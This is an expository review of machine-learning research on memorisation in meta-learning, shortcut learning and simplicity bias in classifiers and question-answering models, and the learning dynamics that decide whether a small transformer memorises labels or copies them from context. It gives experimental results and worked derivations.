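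The method works because the support set and the query share a key, so only a model that uses the support set can reach a low training loss. Step 2 of the five-step argument therefore no longer holds. Raising the entropy would not be enough without the shared key. Drawing a new key for every image instead of every task would raise H(Y′ | X) by the same 2.32 bits, but the support set would contain no information about the query's key, and the labels would be pure noise.

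### Shuffled labels or more varied groups

Standard few-shot training both shuffles the labels and draws a new group of classes for every task. Rajendran and colleagues separated these two changes using three versions of each dataset. In the first column below, the classes stay in fixed groups with fixed labels. In the second, the groups stay fixed but the labels change from task to task. The third column shows the standard procedure. Every task supplies one support example per class. Tasks have five classes, except in D'Claw, where they have two.

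| Accuracy on new classes | Fixed groups, fixed labels | Fixed groups, shuffled labels | New groups, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, MAML | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| MiniImagenet, MAML | 30.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| MiniImagenet, prototypical networks | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.2% |
| MiniImagenet, matching networks | 33.8% | 33.8% | 39.8% |
| D'Claw, MAML | 72.5% | 79.8% | 83.1% |

For MAML on MiniImagenet, shuffling the labels added 12.5 points and regrouping the classes added another 3.3. Rajendran and colleagues conclude that shuffling mattered more, which seems right for this method. But shuffling also increases the number of different tasks. The 64 training classes make only twelve full groups of five, which give twelve tasks with fixed labels and 1,440 with every possible label order. Drawing new groups as well raises the number to about 915 million.

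Rajendran and colleagues collected a small dataset, D'Claw, to check the effect outside the usual benchmarks. A robot claw holds one of ten objects, and the model must judge from a photograph whether the object is the right way round. A robot could use such a classifier to check whether it had turned something correctly. Shuffling accounted for 7.3 of the 10.6 points gained, a pattern similar to that on MiniImagenet. Each test split had only two objects, so the exact sizes of these gains may be unreliable, even averaged over three splits.

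Matching networks copy their labels from the support examples. Prototypical networks average the support examples of each class and choose the class whose average is closest to the query. Neither can ignore the support set, because every label they output comes from it. Renaming the classes doesn't affect their results, so their first two columns are identical.

They still lost 4.7 and 6.0 points when the groups were fixed. Rajendran and colleagues present this as evidence that non-mutually-exclusive tasks harm other methods too, but memorisation as they define it can't be the cause. A better explanation is learner overfitting. If each class appears only with the same four others, the network needs to learn only the features that separate those five. Some of MAML's loss with fixed groups and labels probably has the same cause, so not all of the drop from 46.0% to 30.2% should count as memorisation.

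### Why fixed labels did little harm on Omniglot

The first row of the table is hard to reconcile with a simple account of memorisation. A direct solution fitted all the training tasks, yet the models reached 98.1% on new characters, whereas Yin and colleagues measured 7.8%. Both groups used MAML, 1,200 training characters and a single support drawing per class, but their protocols differed in several ways.

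Rajendran and colleagues used five classes per task and divided the 1,200 characters into 240 fixed groups. They trained for 60,000 steps, measured accuracy on separate validation characters every 1,000 steps, and tested the most accurate checkpoint. Yin and colleagues used twenty classes per task. Each character kept its label, but they drew a new character for each label in every task, so the groups varied. They do not mention early stopping.

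Twenty classes are harder to tell apart than five, but this can't explain much of the gap, because MAML reaches 95.8% on the twenty-class problem with shuffled labels. Judging by the MiniImagenet results, varied groups should have helped Yin and colleagues' models. Early stopping and the network itself are therefore the likelier causes.

*Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* provides some direct evidence for early stopping. When MAML trained on fixed groups of twenty Omniglot characters, its validation accuracy rose at first, then fell as the model began to memorise. Its test accuracy was 22.5%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points. If the runs of Rajendran and colleagues followed a similar course, choosing the best checkpoint would have selected a model from before the fall. The 98.1% would then show that the model used the support set well at some point in training,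 but not that it would have continued to do so.

The network may matter too. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Deconfounding in Meta-learning*, use the same four-block network with which Yao and colleagues got 87.4% on the twenty-class problem with fixed labels. They remark that it overfits less than the deeper network of earlier work. This could explain much of the difference between 87.4% and 7.8%, but it is a remark and not the result of an experiment that varied depth alone. (They count Rajendran and colleagues among the users of the deeper network, although Rajendran and colleagues report keeping the architecture of the original MAML code.)

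Early stopping does not always prevent memorisation. The MiniImagenet models also used the best validation checkpoint and still scored only 30.2% with fixed groups and labels. They had only twelve groups to learn from, compared with 240 for the Omniglot models. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that models can avoid memorising if they have enough training data, and this difference is consistent with that explanation. But photographs are also harder to compare than handwritten characters, so a fair test would vary the number of groups within one dataset.

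### Shifting the angles in the pose task

For the pose task, Rajendran and colleagues add the same random amount to every angle in a task, in both the support set and the queries, and wrap the results to stay within one turn. In effect, this gives the object a new canonical pose. The direct solution then fails because no single stored zero angle for a sofa is right in every task. The shifted tasks are also realistic, since a new object at test time has an unfamiliar zero angle too.

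With conditional neural processes, shifts drawn from a continuous range reduced the error, and they worked best when combined with meta-regularisation. With MAML, continuous shifts narrowed the gap between training and test error, but the model underfitted the training tasks, possibly because the gradients had become too noisy. Rajendran and colleagues therefore used just four values, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, apparently as fractions of a full turn. Four equally likely shifts add 2 bits of conditional entropy.

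More entropy reduced the error only up to a point. Plain MAML had its lowest error with two possible shifts, or 1 bit of entropy, and meta-regularised MAML had its lowest with four. Beyond that, the error rose for both. The theorem gives the amount of information that the model must get from the support set, but does not show whether the model will learn to get it through gradient descent.

The same experiments corrected the MAML baseline:

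| MAML's mean squared error on new objects (standard deviation) | Original angles | Shifted angles |
|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 5.39 (1.31) | 4.99 (1.22) |
| Without weight decay | 3.74 (0.64) | 2.34 (0.66) |

Removing weight decay, without changing the tasks or adding a penalty, closes more than half of the gap between plain MAML's error and the 2.26 that Yin and colleagues reached with meta-regularisation. Much of the original error therefore came from regularising the baseline too heavily for it to fit the data. If memorisation had been the main problem, removing a regulariser should have made it worse, at least on the view that memorising models are more complex.

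Shifting the angles still helped after this correction, reducing the error from 3.74 to 2.34, a large improvement relative to the spread between runs. With weight decay, the improvement was 0.40, well within the spread. So the pose task has a memorisation problem, but a smaller one than the first results suggested. Rajendran and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the 2.26, even with the public code and settings from its authors, and they say some other setting may have been wrong.

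### What later remedies change

Yao and colleagues object that a shared shift teaches the model very little, because a network can learn to undo a constant by adjusting a single bias term and so gets little practice in using the support set for anything else. This objection applies less to the pose task, where the unknown is a constant (the object's canonical pose), than to problems such as predicting how strongly a drug compound acts on a protein, where each protein is a task and the model must learn which features of a compound matter. On four groups of such tasks, a shared shift raised the average squared correlation between prediction and measurement by at most 0.03, and in one group it made no difference.

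Their alternative, MetaMix, is a form of *task interpolation*. It mixes the features and labels of each query with those of a support example, using the same proportions for both, and computes the outer-loop loss on the mixtures. For classification they add Channel Shuffle, which replaces some features of one class with those of another. With fixed labels, the two methods together raised MAML's accuracy from 87.4% to 92.1% on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot and from 32.9% to 39.3% on 5-way 1-shot MiniImagenet.

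It is less clear that MetaMix works by making the model depend on the support set. When Yao and colleagues blended queries only with other queries, Omniglot accuracy still rose to 90.7%, compared with 91.5% for MetaMix alone. Ordinary smoothing of the training data therefore accounts for most of the gain on Omniglot, but less than a third of it on MiniImagenet. With fixed labels, the two images and their proportions still determine the label of a blend, so a direct solution is still possible in principle, whereas conflicting labels rule it out.

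*Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* also keeps the labels fixed, despite its title. It penalises the model when its adapted weights for different tasks are close together, on the grounds that a memorising MAML model ends up with nearly the same weights for every task. This raised accuracy on 20-way Omniglot from 22.5% to 58.4%, but the standard deviation was 13.9 points, and other settings of the penalty gave accuracies from 24% to 42%. One weakness is that weights can move apart in directions that hardly affect the predictions.

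*Gradient augmentation* changes the network during training. In *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) remove some weights before the model adapts, so that the remaining weights have to fit the support set again. They then add the gradients from several such pruned networks to the usual update. One version removes the weights that seem to carry the most memorised information, based on how much removing each one changes the loss on the queries. Wang and colleagues call conflicting labels an "effective but short-lived" defence against memorisation, and conclude that conflict between tasks is not enough by itself.

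Jiang and colleagues offer a causal account of why these remedies work. All the tasks share one set of labels, which influences both the starting weights from the previous training step and the update to them. In causal terms, the labels are a *confounder*, a common cause that can make two things correlate even if neither affects the other. On this view, changing the labels between steps breaks the link, while regularisation only weakens it. The account led them to two more remedies: switching off random parts of the network when it answers the queries (dropout), and also training it to sort examples into a few broad bins.

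| MAML with fixed labels or canonical poses | What changes | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot | Pose error, 15 support images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | Nothing | 87.4% | 32.9% | 2.41 |
| Shared shift | The labels | not applicable | not applicable | 2.15 |
| Interpolation | The query examples | 92.1% | 39.3% | 2.00 |
| Dropout and bins | The network and its loss | 92.9% | 39.9% | 1.93 |

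These figures come from Yao and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues, who used the same set-up. Dropout and bins beat interpolation by 0.8 points on Omniglot, slightly more than the measurement uncertainty, but the differences on MiniImagenet and the pose task are within that uncertainty. Such a small lead gives little reason to prefer the causal account to the simpler explanation that any noise helps if it makes answers harder to memorise. Shuffling the labels is still the most effective remedy where it is possible. Plain MAML with shuffled labels does better on both image datasets than any of the later methods do with fixed labels.

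### Where random labels do harm

Shuffling works well for handwritten characters because their labels are arbitrary. An unfamiliar character's shape doesn't indicate whether its label should be 0 or 1, so a model loses nothing by learning not to predict the label from the query alone.

In many problems, the input reveals something about the answer, and a full random permutation of the labels destroys that information by making every label equally likely for every input. In the prescription example, symptoms and treatments are closely related, so Yin and colleagues rule out assigning labels at random. A good system would learn the usual treatment for each set of symptoms from all its patients, then adjust it using each patient's own history. If the drug names changed at random from one patient to the next, the system would have to work out from each history which drug suits which symptoms,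 and few histories are long enough for that.

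## Classifiers given two sufficient cues: how gradient training divides the work

Where relabelling would do harm, the direct solution and the context-using strategy are both available, and the training procedure determines which one the model learns. This is easier to study in ordinary classifiers. A photograph of a cow usually also shows grass, so a classifier can recognise cow photographs by detecting either the animal or the grass. Experimenters can change one cue while keeping the other fixed to see which one the classifier relies on.

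### Ignoring the support set as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on systematically different data, where the intended rule would still work. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned their locations. It could have done just as well in training by using shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

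The lookup table in the four-character game fits this definition, since it fails only on new characters. It uses the query and neglects the support set, just as the other model uses location and neglects shape.

The comparison is limited because one short rule about location covers every star and moon, while the table needs a separate entry for each character. A bias towards simple cues could therefore favour location over shape without favouring the table over copying.

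### Two illustrations

The two illustrative models below are small enough to solve by hand. Each has two cues that always agree with the label y, which is −1 or +1. Each trains by gradient flow on the squared loss ½(y − ŷ)².

#### A strong cue and a weak cue

Give the cues strengths 3 and 1, so that ŷ = (3w₁ + w₂)y. This is the two-weight model from the discussion of implicit bias. Write r = 1 − 3w₁ − w₂ for the error that remains. The weights then change at the rates

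dw₁/dt = 3r,  dw₂/dt = r.

Since w₁ always grows three times as fast as w₂ and both start at zero, w₁ = 3w₂ throughout. Training stops when r = 0, which means 9w₂ + w₂ = 1. So w₂ = 0.1 and w₁ = 0.3, and the strong cue contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the output. A cue's strength both makes its weight grow faster and multiplies that weight in the output, so for strengths s₁ and s₂, the first cue's share is s₁²/(s₁² + s₂²).

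#### A direct weight and a product

Now give both cues strength 1, but let the second act through two weights multiplied together, so that ŷ = (u + ab)y. Start u at 0, and a and b at 0.01. With r = 1 − u − ab,

du/dt = r,  da/dt = rb,  db/dt = ra.

The weights a and b start equal and stay equal, so dividing da/dt by du/dt gives da/du = a. The solution is a = 0.01 exp(u), so ab = 0.0001 exp(2u). Training stops when u + 0.0001 exp(2u) = 1, which gives u ≈ 0.9993 and ab ≈ 0.0007.

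The product has grown sevenfold, but from so small a start that it hardly affects the output. The direct weight absorbed the error first. If a and b start at 0.5 instead, the same calculation gives u ≈ 0.42 and ab ≈ 0.58, and the product does most of the work. So the product is not harder to learn in itself, only from small starting weights. (Copying in a transformer also needs several learned parts to work together, which makes the product a crude stand-in for it.)

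Both models are given their cues, whereas a real network has to learn to extract them. They also leave out noise, random batches and any means of memorising single examples, and they use squared loss, which lets training stop at an exact fit. Classifiers normally train on *cross-entropy*, a loss that keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the right answer, so the error never reaches zero and u never stops growing. The relation ab = 0.0001 exp(2u) still holds because the same error term drives all three weights. The product overtakes the direct weight at u ≈ 5.45, when the loss is about 0.00002. In this model the neglect of the product is therefore temporary, but it lasts a long time because the gradient shrinks along with the loss.

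### Cues that are always right

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong it can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate across five bands, needs four.

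In one of Shah and colleagues' datasets, each example had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features. In another, each had one 5-slab feature and 49 7-slab features. Each feature alone was enough to determine the label. After training, they shuffled the values of some features among the test examples, which broke the link between those features and the label. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced the networks' ranking score from 1.0 (perfect) to 0.5 (chance). Shuffling all the others at once left it at 1.0. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one. The networks were able to learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them once Shah and colleagues removed the simple one.

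Such complete neglect of one cue resembles the product model more than the linear model's 90-to-10 split. Shah and colleagues also found it in images. They stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car, or a 1 on a photograph of a truck, and trained four standard image networks to tell the two pairs apart. All four relied entirely on the digit. The two cues were not quite equally useful in this test, however. One network reached only 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so using the digit may simply have given a lower loss.

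*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the stacked images and reports that networks generally do use the photograph, when their top-ranked components are taken as their most important features. If so, a network can contain a cue that shuffling experiments do not detect.

#### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) offers an explanation for why a classifier neglects one of two sufficient cues. With cross-entropy, the gradient from each example is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. For two classes, this probability is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.01 once the model is 99% sure of the right answer. If one cue has already made the model sure of almost every example, little gradient remains for learning the other. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics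 of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it described frequent features slowing the learning of rare ones.

In the formal definition, feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained model's response to feature 2:

dz₂\*/d(s₁²) < 0,

where s₁ is the strength of feature 1 and z₂\* is the response to feature 2 at the end of training. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens for two slightly coupled features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that its output is linear in its weights. The linear illustration has the same property even with squared loss, since the weak cue's share of the output falls as the strong cue gets stronger.

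They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the groups were moved just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

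Pezeshki and colleagues propose *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the model's output. The penalty keeps any one cue from making the model extremely confident, so other cues continue to receive gradient. The aim is to teach the second cue rather than remove the first. They compare the problem to a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow, and see no harm in a reader learning to follow the arrows as long as the reader also learns chess.

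The evidence that networks neglect cues is stronger than the evidence that gradient starvation is the mechanism. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) accepts the idea but notes that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a simple linear task where spectral decoupling works even though the task violates one of the theory's assumptions. They also object that simplicity bias describes what networks learn early but does not explain why a better cue never catches up.

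### Cues that are right most of the time

If both cues always predict the label, a model that has learned one of them has no errors left to correct. If the cue it has learned is right only 90% of the time, the model must learn another cue or memorise the exceptions to fit the remaining 10% of examples.

Networks can neglect a feature even when it predicts the label better than the one they use. Shah and colleagues made their linear feature predict the label correctly only 95% of the time and kept the 7-slab features perfectly predictive. The networks still used only the linear feature. Their accuracy was about 95% on test data but between 98.4% and 99.9% on training data, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. The training set was large enough for networks trained without the linear feature to learn the slabs and score 100%.

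The coloured digits that Pezeshki and colleagues used pose a different problem, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matches the label in 80% of one part of the training data and 90% of the other. Reducing the loss is therefore enough to explain why a model trained in the ordinary way used colour. On a test set where colour matched the label only 10% of the time, ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%. But spectral decoupling lowered training accuracy by 21 points, and its tuning relied on access to the test conditions.

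On blank images that contained only the misleading colour, both models scored 9.4%. The model trained with spectral decoupling had therefore learned the colour too, and did better on whole digits because it had also learned their shapes.

A more natural example is CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is a misleading cue. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Pezeshki and colleagues reported that accuracy on the worst-classified group was 40.4% with ordinary training and 83.2% with spectral decoupling. Puli and colleagues later measured 72.8% and 81.4%, after tuning the learning rate and weight decay for both methods. Most of the gap disappeared with a better-tuned baseline, much as it did in the pose task.

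Exceptions to a shortcut can also help a model learn the intended rule. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) measured gradients in models trained on data where a shortcut worked 90% of the time. The examples that contradicted the shortcut produced about 9 to 17 times as much gradient as those that agreed with it, because the model was already confident about the agreeing ones. Gradient starvation on the majority therefore leaves further learning to be guided by the minority. However, one-layer models remained stuck on the shortcut when it worked at least 70% of the time.

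*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest total description of a rule and of the labels that the rule leaves uncertain. A cue that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than this cue, it gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples, and the learner should then switch to it. If the simple cue is also perfect, the complex rule never gives a shorter description, however much data there is. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. More data should therefore help against a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, but not against one that never fails in training.

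### Whether larger models rely more on misleading cues

The five-step argument concerns overparameterised models. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size. They gave each combination of label and misleading cue equal total weight in the loss, so that rare combinations such as blond men counted as much as common ones, and recorded the error on the worst-performing group.

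On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. Wider networks fitted the training data perfectly, but their worst-group error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, where the background is correlated with the type of bird, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features. No model that fitted all the training data had a worst-group error below 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

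Larger models had higher worst-group error only with the reweighted loss. Under ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size. The experiments therefore show that large models can undo the benefit of reweighting, not that small models avoid shortcuts by default.

Sagawa and colleagues think that large models tend to memorise as few examples as possible. In their synthetic data, for example, a misleading attribute matches the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples. The input gives this attribute almost without noise, so a model that uses it must memorise the 300 exceptions. The intended cue is the average of 100 noisy numbers, which has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. A model that relies on that average must memorise roughly 480 examples, so using the misleading attribute leaves fewer to memorise.

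Discarding data from the common groups changes this balance. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training images, with equal numbers in every group, and a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1%. When the groups in the synthetic data were balanced, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average.

In meta-learning, a preference for memorising few examples would favour copying over the lookup table, at least with many training characters.

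Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, revise the account for ordinary training. In their setup, labels depend only on an intended feature and noise, but a misleading feature is correlated with the intended one. To measure reliance on the misleading feature, they replace the intended feature with an unrelated one, such as swapping a boat for a truck while keeping the blue background, and check whether the output still follows the original label. Given enough data, linear regression without regularisation does not rely on the misleading feature on average, but adding a penalty on the size of the weights introduces this reliance.

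Bombari and Mondelli then prove that a very wide model with random features behaves like a linear regression with a weight penalty, even when trained without one. The strength of this penalty depends on the activation function. In one experiment it was about 0.05 for a common activation function and 0.005 for a nearly linear one, and only the model with the common function relied noticeably on the misleading feature. So width alone does not determine whether a model relies on that feature. They also show that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where reliance on the misleading feature is still increasing, so tuning for average performance can increase that reliance.

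### The bias towards large margins

Puli and colleagues found shortcut learning in a model with fewer weights than training examples. Each input has 300 numbers: the label itself, a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and 298 numbers that are noise. They trained a linear model with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples, then tested it on data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. A model that used only the first number would have scored 100% on both sets. The trained model scored 100% in training but under 40% on the test, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

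The explanation relies on the *margin* of an example, which is the model's output multiplied by the true label. The margin is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence. On data that a linear model can separate, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. An output of 1 needs a weight of 1 on the perfect cue but only 0.1 on the shortcut, because the shortcut is ten times as large. The shortcut gets about 100 training examples wrong, but small weights on the many noise inputs can correct them, and the weights can still be smaller overall than with the perfect cue.

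Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue if the shortcut is large enough and the exceptions few enough. With d inputs, k exceptions and n examples, one condition is d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) for some unspecified constant C₁. In their experiment this becomes 300 ≥ 800 C₁, which holds only if C₁ is below about 0.37. The theorem may therefore not apply to the experiment, in which case slow training could explain part of the result.

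The choice of loss can change which cue the model learns. Puli and colleagues also prove that a model that gives every example the same margin can use only the perfect cue on these data. An exact fit under squared loss gives every example a margin of 1, so squared loss would lead to the perfect cue where cross-entropy led to the shortcut. This agrees with Bombari and Mondelli's result for unregularised regression.

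Puli and colleagues tested four losses that discourage very large margins, and all four improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, Waterbirds and a set of online comments. One of them, spectral decoupling, raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8% to 80.5%. Either relief from gradient starvation or more equal margins could explain why spectral decoupling works, and its success does not show which explanation is right.

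These experiments ask different things of a model:

| Experiment | Cue the model relied on, and how often it was right in training | Cue the model neglected or used less |
|---|---|---|
| Slabs (Shah and colleagues) | Linear feature, 100% | 5-slabs, 100% |
| Noisy version (Shah and colleagues) | Linear feature, 95% | 7-slabs, 100% |
| Linear task (Puli and colleagues) | Large shortcut, 90% | Label itself, 100% |
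| Synthetic groups (Sagawa and colleagues) | Misleading attribute, 90% | Noisy average, 84% |
| Coloured digits (Pezeshki and colleagues) | Colour, 80–90% | Shape, 75% |

Only the slabs in the top row have the tie between cues that step 2 of the five-step argument assumes. The noisy slabs and the linear task are stronger evidence of a bias in training, because the models neglected a cue that would have fitted all the data. In the bottom two rows, the misleading cue was also the more accurate one.

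### Measuring ease before the contest

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", and that ease depends on the architecture, training data, loss and optimiser together. A convolutional network, for instance, could not have learned the locations of the stars and moons. But if "easiest" only means "whatever the network learned", the claim is true by definition and cannot be used to predict which solution a network will learn. Making such predictions requires a measure of ease that can be applied before training a network on both cues.

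Researchers have measured a feature's simplicity in several ways. Shah and colleagues count linear pieces. Bombari and Mondelli use the largest eigenvalue of the feature's covariance, which is high when the feature varies mostly in a few directions. When they lowered this value for the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs, their models relied on the backgrounds less. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses the number of bits whose parity a model must compute, and keeps this separate from how often the feature predicts the label. All of these measures suit data that researchers have constructed or divided up themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general and rigorous definition of a "feature", which is why earlier work relied on partly synthetic data.

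Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, ran this kind of test on real text. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on questions that any of several shortcuts could answer, then tested them on questions where only one shortcut worked. When the answer was a phrase in a passage, both models relied most on looking in the first sentence. In multiple-choice questions, they relied most on a single word that tends to appear in correct options.

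To measure ease separately, Shinoda and colleagues built datasets in which only one shortcut worked and estimated the *description length* of the labels. They trained a model on a small portion of the data, used it to predict the next portion, added that portion to the training set and repeated the process. The description length is the sum of −log₂ p over all the answers, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer before training on it. The description is short when the model learns the shortcut from few examples.

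| Dataset | Shortcut used most, in kilobits (BERT / RoBERTa) | Alternatives, in kilobits (BERT / RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | First sentence: 4.65 / 4.22 | Matching words: 4.94 / 3.73; matching answer type: 5.75 / 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | First sentence: 6.28 / 5.37 | Matching words: 12.24 / 9.08; matching answer type: 11.76 / 8.83 |
| RACE | Telltale word: 0.52 / 0.41 | Word overlap: 4.16 / 3.55 |
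| ReClor | Telltale word: 0.33 / 0.28 | Word overlap: 0.55 / 0.52 |

In seven of the eight cases, the model relied most on the shortcut with the shortest description. The exception is RoBERTa on SQuAD, which relied on the first sentence although matching words had a shorter description. This is decent evidence that the ease of a shortcut predicts which one a model will use, and it isn't circular, because the description lengths come from separate training runs. But those runs use the same models, so they don't explain why a shortcut is easy.

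Two results suggest that "always" is too strong. On the multiple-choice questions, both models relied more on word overlap early in training and switched to the telltale word later, so the cue a model learns first is not necessarily the one it ends up using. On the passages, the models did somewhat better when word matching or type matching was available than when no shortcut was, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

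Recent work also suggests that how easily a network learns a cue depends on more than the cue itself. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) derives that gradient descent favours shortcuts when it computes each step from the full dataset, and the intended features when it uses small random batches. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares optimisers experimentally and finds that they share some patterns while others depend on the optimiser. Some of the bias may exist before training. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks with random weights favour simple functions because of their activation functions.

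The method of Shinoda and colleagues would apply to meta-learning. One could train a model on fixed-label tasks with the support set left out, so that only the direct solution works, and separately on tasks with reshuffled labels, so that only copying works. One could then compare the two description lengths to predict which strategy the model should learn when both are available. The prediction should switch from the direct solution to copying as the number of characters grows.

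## A small transformer in which memorising and copying race each other

A very small transformer switches from stored labels to copying as the number of items grows. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained it on an enlarged version of the four-character game. They created K items, each a list of 63 random numbers, and gave every item a fixed random label, −1 or +1. Each training sequence contained 100 of these items with their labels, followed by one of the same 100 items without its label as the query.

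As in the fixed-label version of that game, the network could either copy the matching item's label or recall it from its weights. It had one attention layer followed by a small feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer compares the query with the items in the context and passes on a weighted mixture of information from them.

Nguyen and Reddy tested copying on new items with new random labels, and memory on training items with no match in the context. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on both tests. Chan, Santoro and colleagues had also tested the two abilities separately, using Omniglot.

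### A switch near 10,000 items

The networks passed the memory test and failed the copying test when K was well below 10,000, and did the opposite when K was well above it. The change was sharp, and near the threshold the outcome depended on the random seed. In about 250 runs with K close to the threshold, most networks either learned to copy fairly early or still had not done so when training ended, after up to 450,000 steps.

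Copying also appeared suddenly. Accuracy on new items stayed at chance for a long stretch of training and then jumped to nearly 100%.

It makes sense that more items favour copying. Every training sequence gives the model practice in copying, whichever items it contains, but practice in recalling only the query's label. Training used 128 sequences per step, so each item was the query about once every 8 steps with 1,000 items, and about once every 78 steps with 10,000.

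### Adding a remembered label to a copied one

To work out when copying wins, Nguyen and Reddy replaced the transformer with a simpler model. The MLP sees only the query, the attention layer supplies only a label from the context, and the model adds their outputs:

z = z_MLP + z_ATT.

Each output is a *logit*, a number whose sign gives the predicted label and whose size gives the confidence. A total of 0 means 50% confidence, and a total of 3 means 95%.

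The model also reduces the attention layer to two learned numbers. The first, β, sets how strongly the query attends to items that resemble it. If different items have nothing in common, the matching item receives a share

e^β / (e^β + N − 1)

of the attention, where N is the number of items in the context. With N = 100, the share is 1% at β = 0 and 97% at β = 8. The second number, w, sets how much the retrieved labels add to the logit. Copying needs both to be large, and both start near zero.

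### How memorisation slows copying down

Early in training, gradient descent changes the two numbers at the rates

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w),  dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β.

Here c₁ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts at 0.5, before any training, and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorises the items. The other quantity, c₂, also depends on the MLP, but it matters less because it only rises from about 0.5 to 1. Because c₁ multiplies both rates, copying is learned proportionally more slowly as memorisation lowers c₁. This is gradient starvation, as in the classifiers with two sufficient cues, but here there is an explicit formula for the slowdown.

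Nguyen and Reddy solve the equations approximately for a model that starts with w = 0 and β = β₀. Copying appears at the time t when

2 ∫₀ᵗ c₁(s) ds ≈ √(2π) N e^(−β₀).

The left side is like a clock that runs at normal speed while c₁ is 0.5 and slows down as c₁ falls. For N = 100 and β₀ = 0, copying appears when the clock reaches about 250. These units are proportional to training steps, but the theory does not fix the conversion. If c₁ stayed constant, the wait would be:

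| Average probability the MLP gives to the right label | c₁ | Time until copying appears |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 250 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 2,500 |
| 99.5% | 0.005 | 25,000 |

In real training c₁ keeps falling, so the clock may stop before it reaches 250. Suppose, for illustration, that c₁ decays as 0.5 e^(−t/T), where a larger T means slower memorisation. The clock never gets past T. Copying appears at about time 290 with T = 1,000, at about 540 with T = 300, and at about 870 with T = 260. With T = 200 it never appears, because memorisation has removed the error that would have driven it. Only a narrow range of T gives a long but finite wait, which is why so few runs learned to copy late.

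At first, memorisation slows the learning of copying but not the reverse, because the attention layer adds almost nothing to the prediction until copying appears. Copying then accounts for most of the labels, and memorisation slows by a factor of about e^(−w). Networks with many items therefore failed the memory test even though their MLPs could still learn.

### Why copying appears suddenly, and only in some runs

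The equation for β contains e^β, so β grows faster as it gets larger. In the approximate solution, with c₁ held constant, β reaches 1 only after 84% of the wait. By then the matching item's share of the attention has risen from 1% to 2.7%, which would produce almost no improvement on the copying test, so nearly all the visible improvement comes in the last sixth of the wait.

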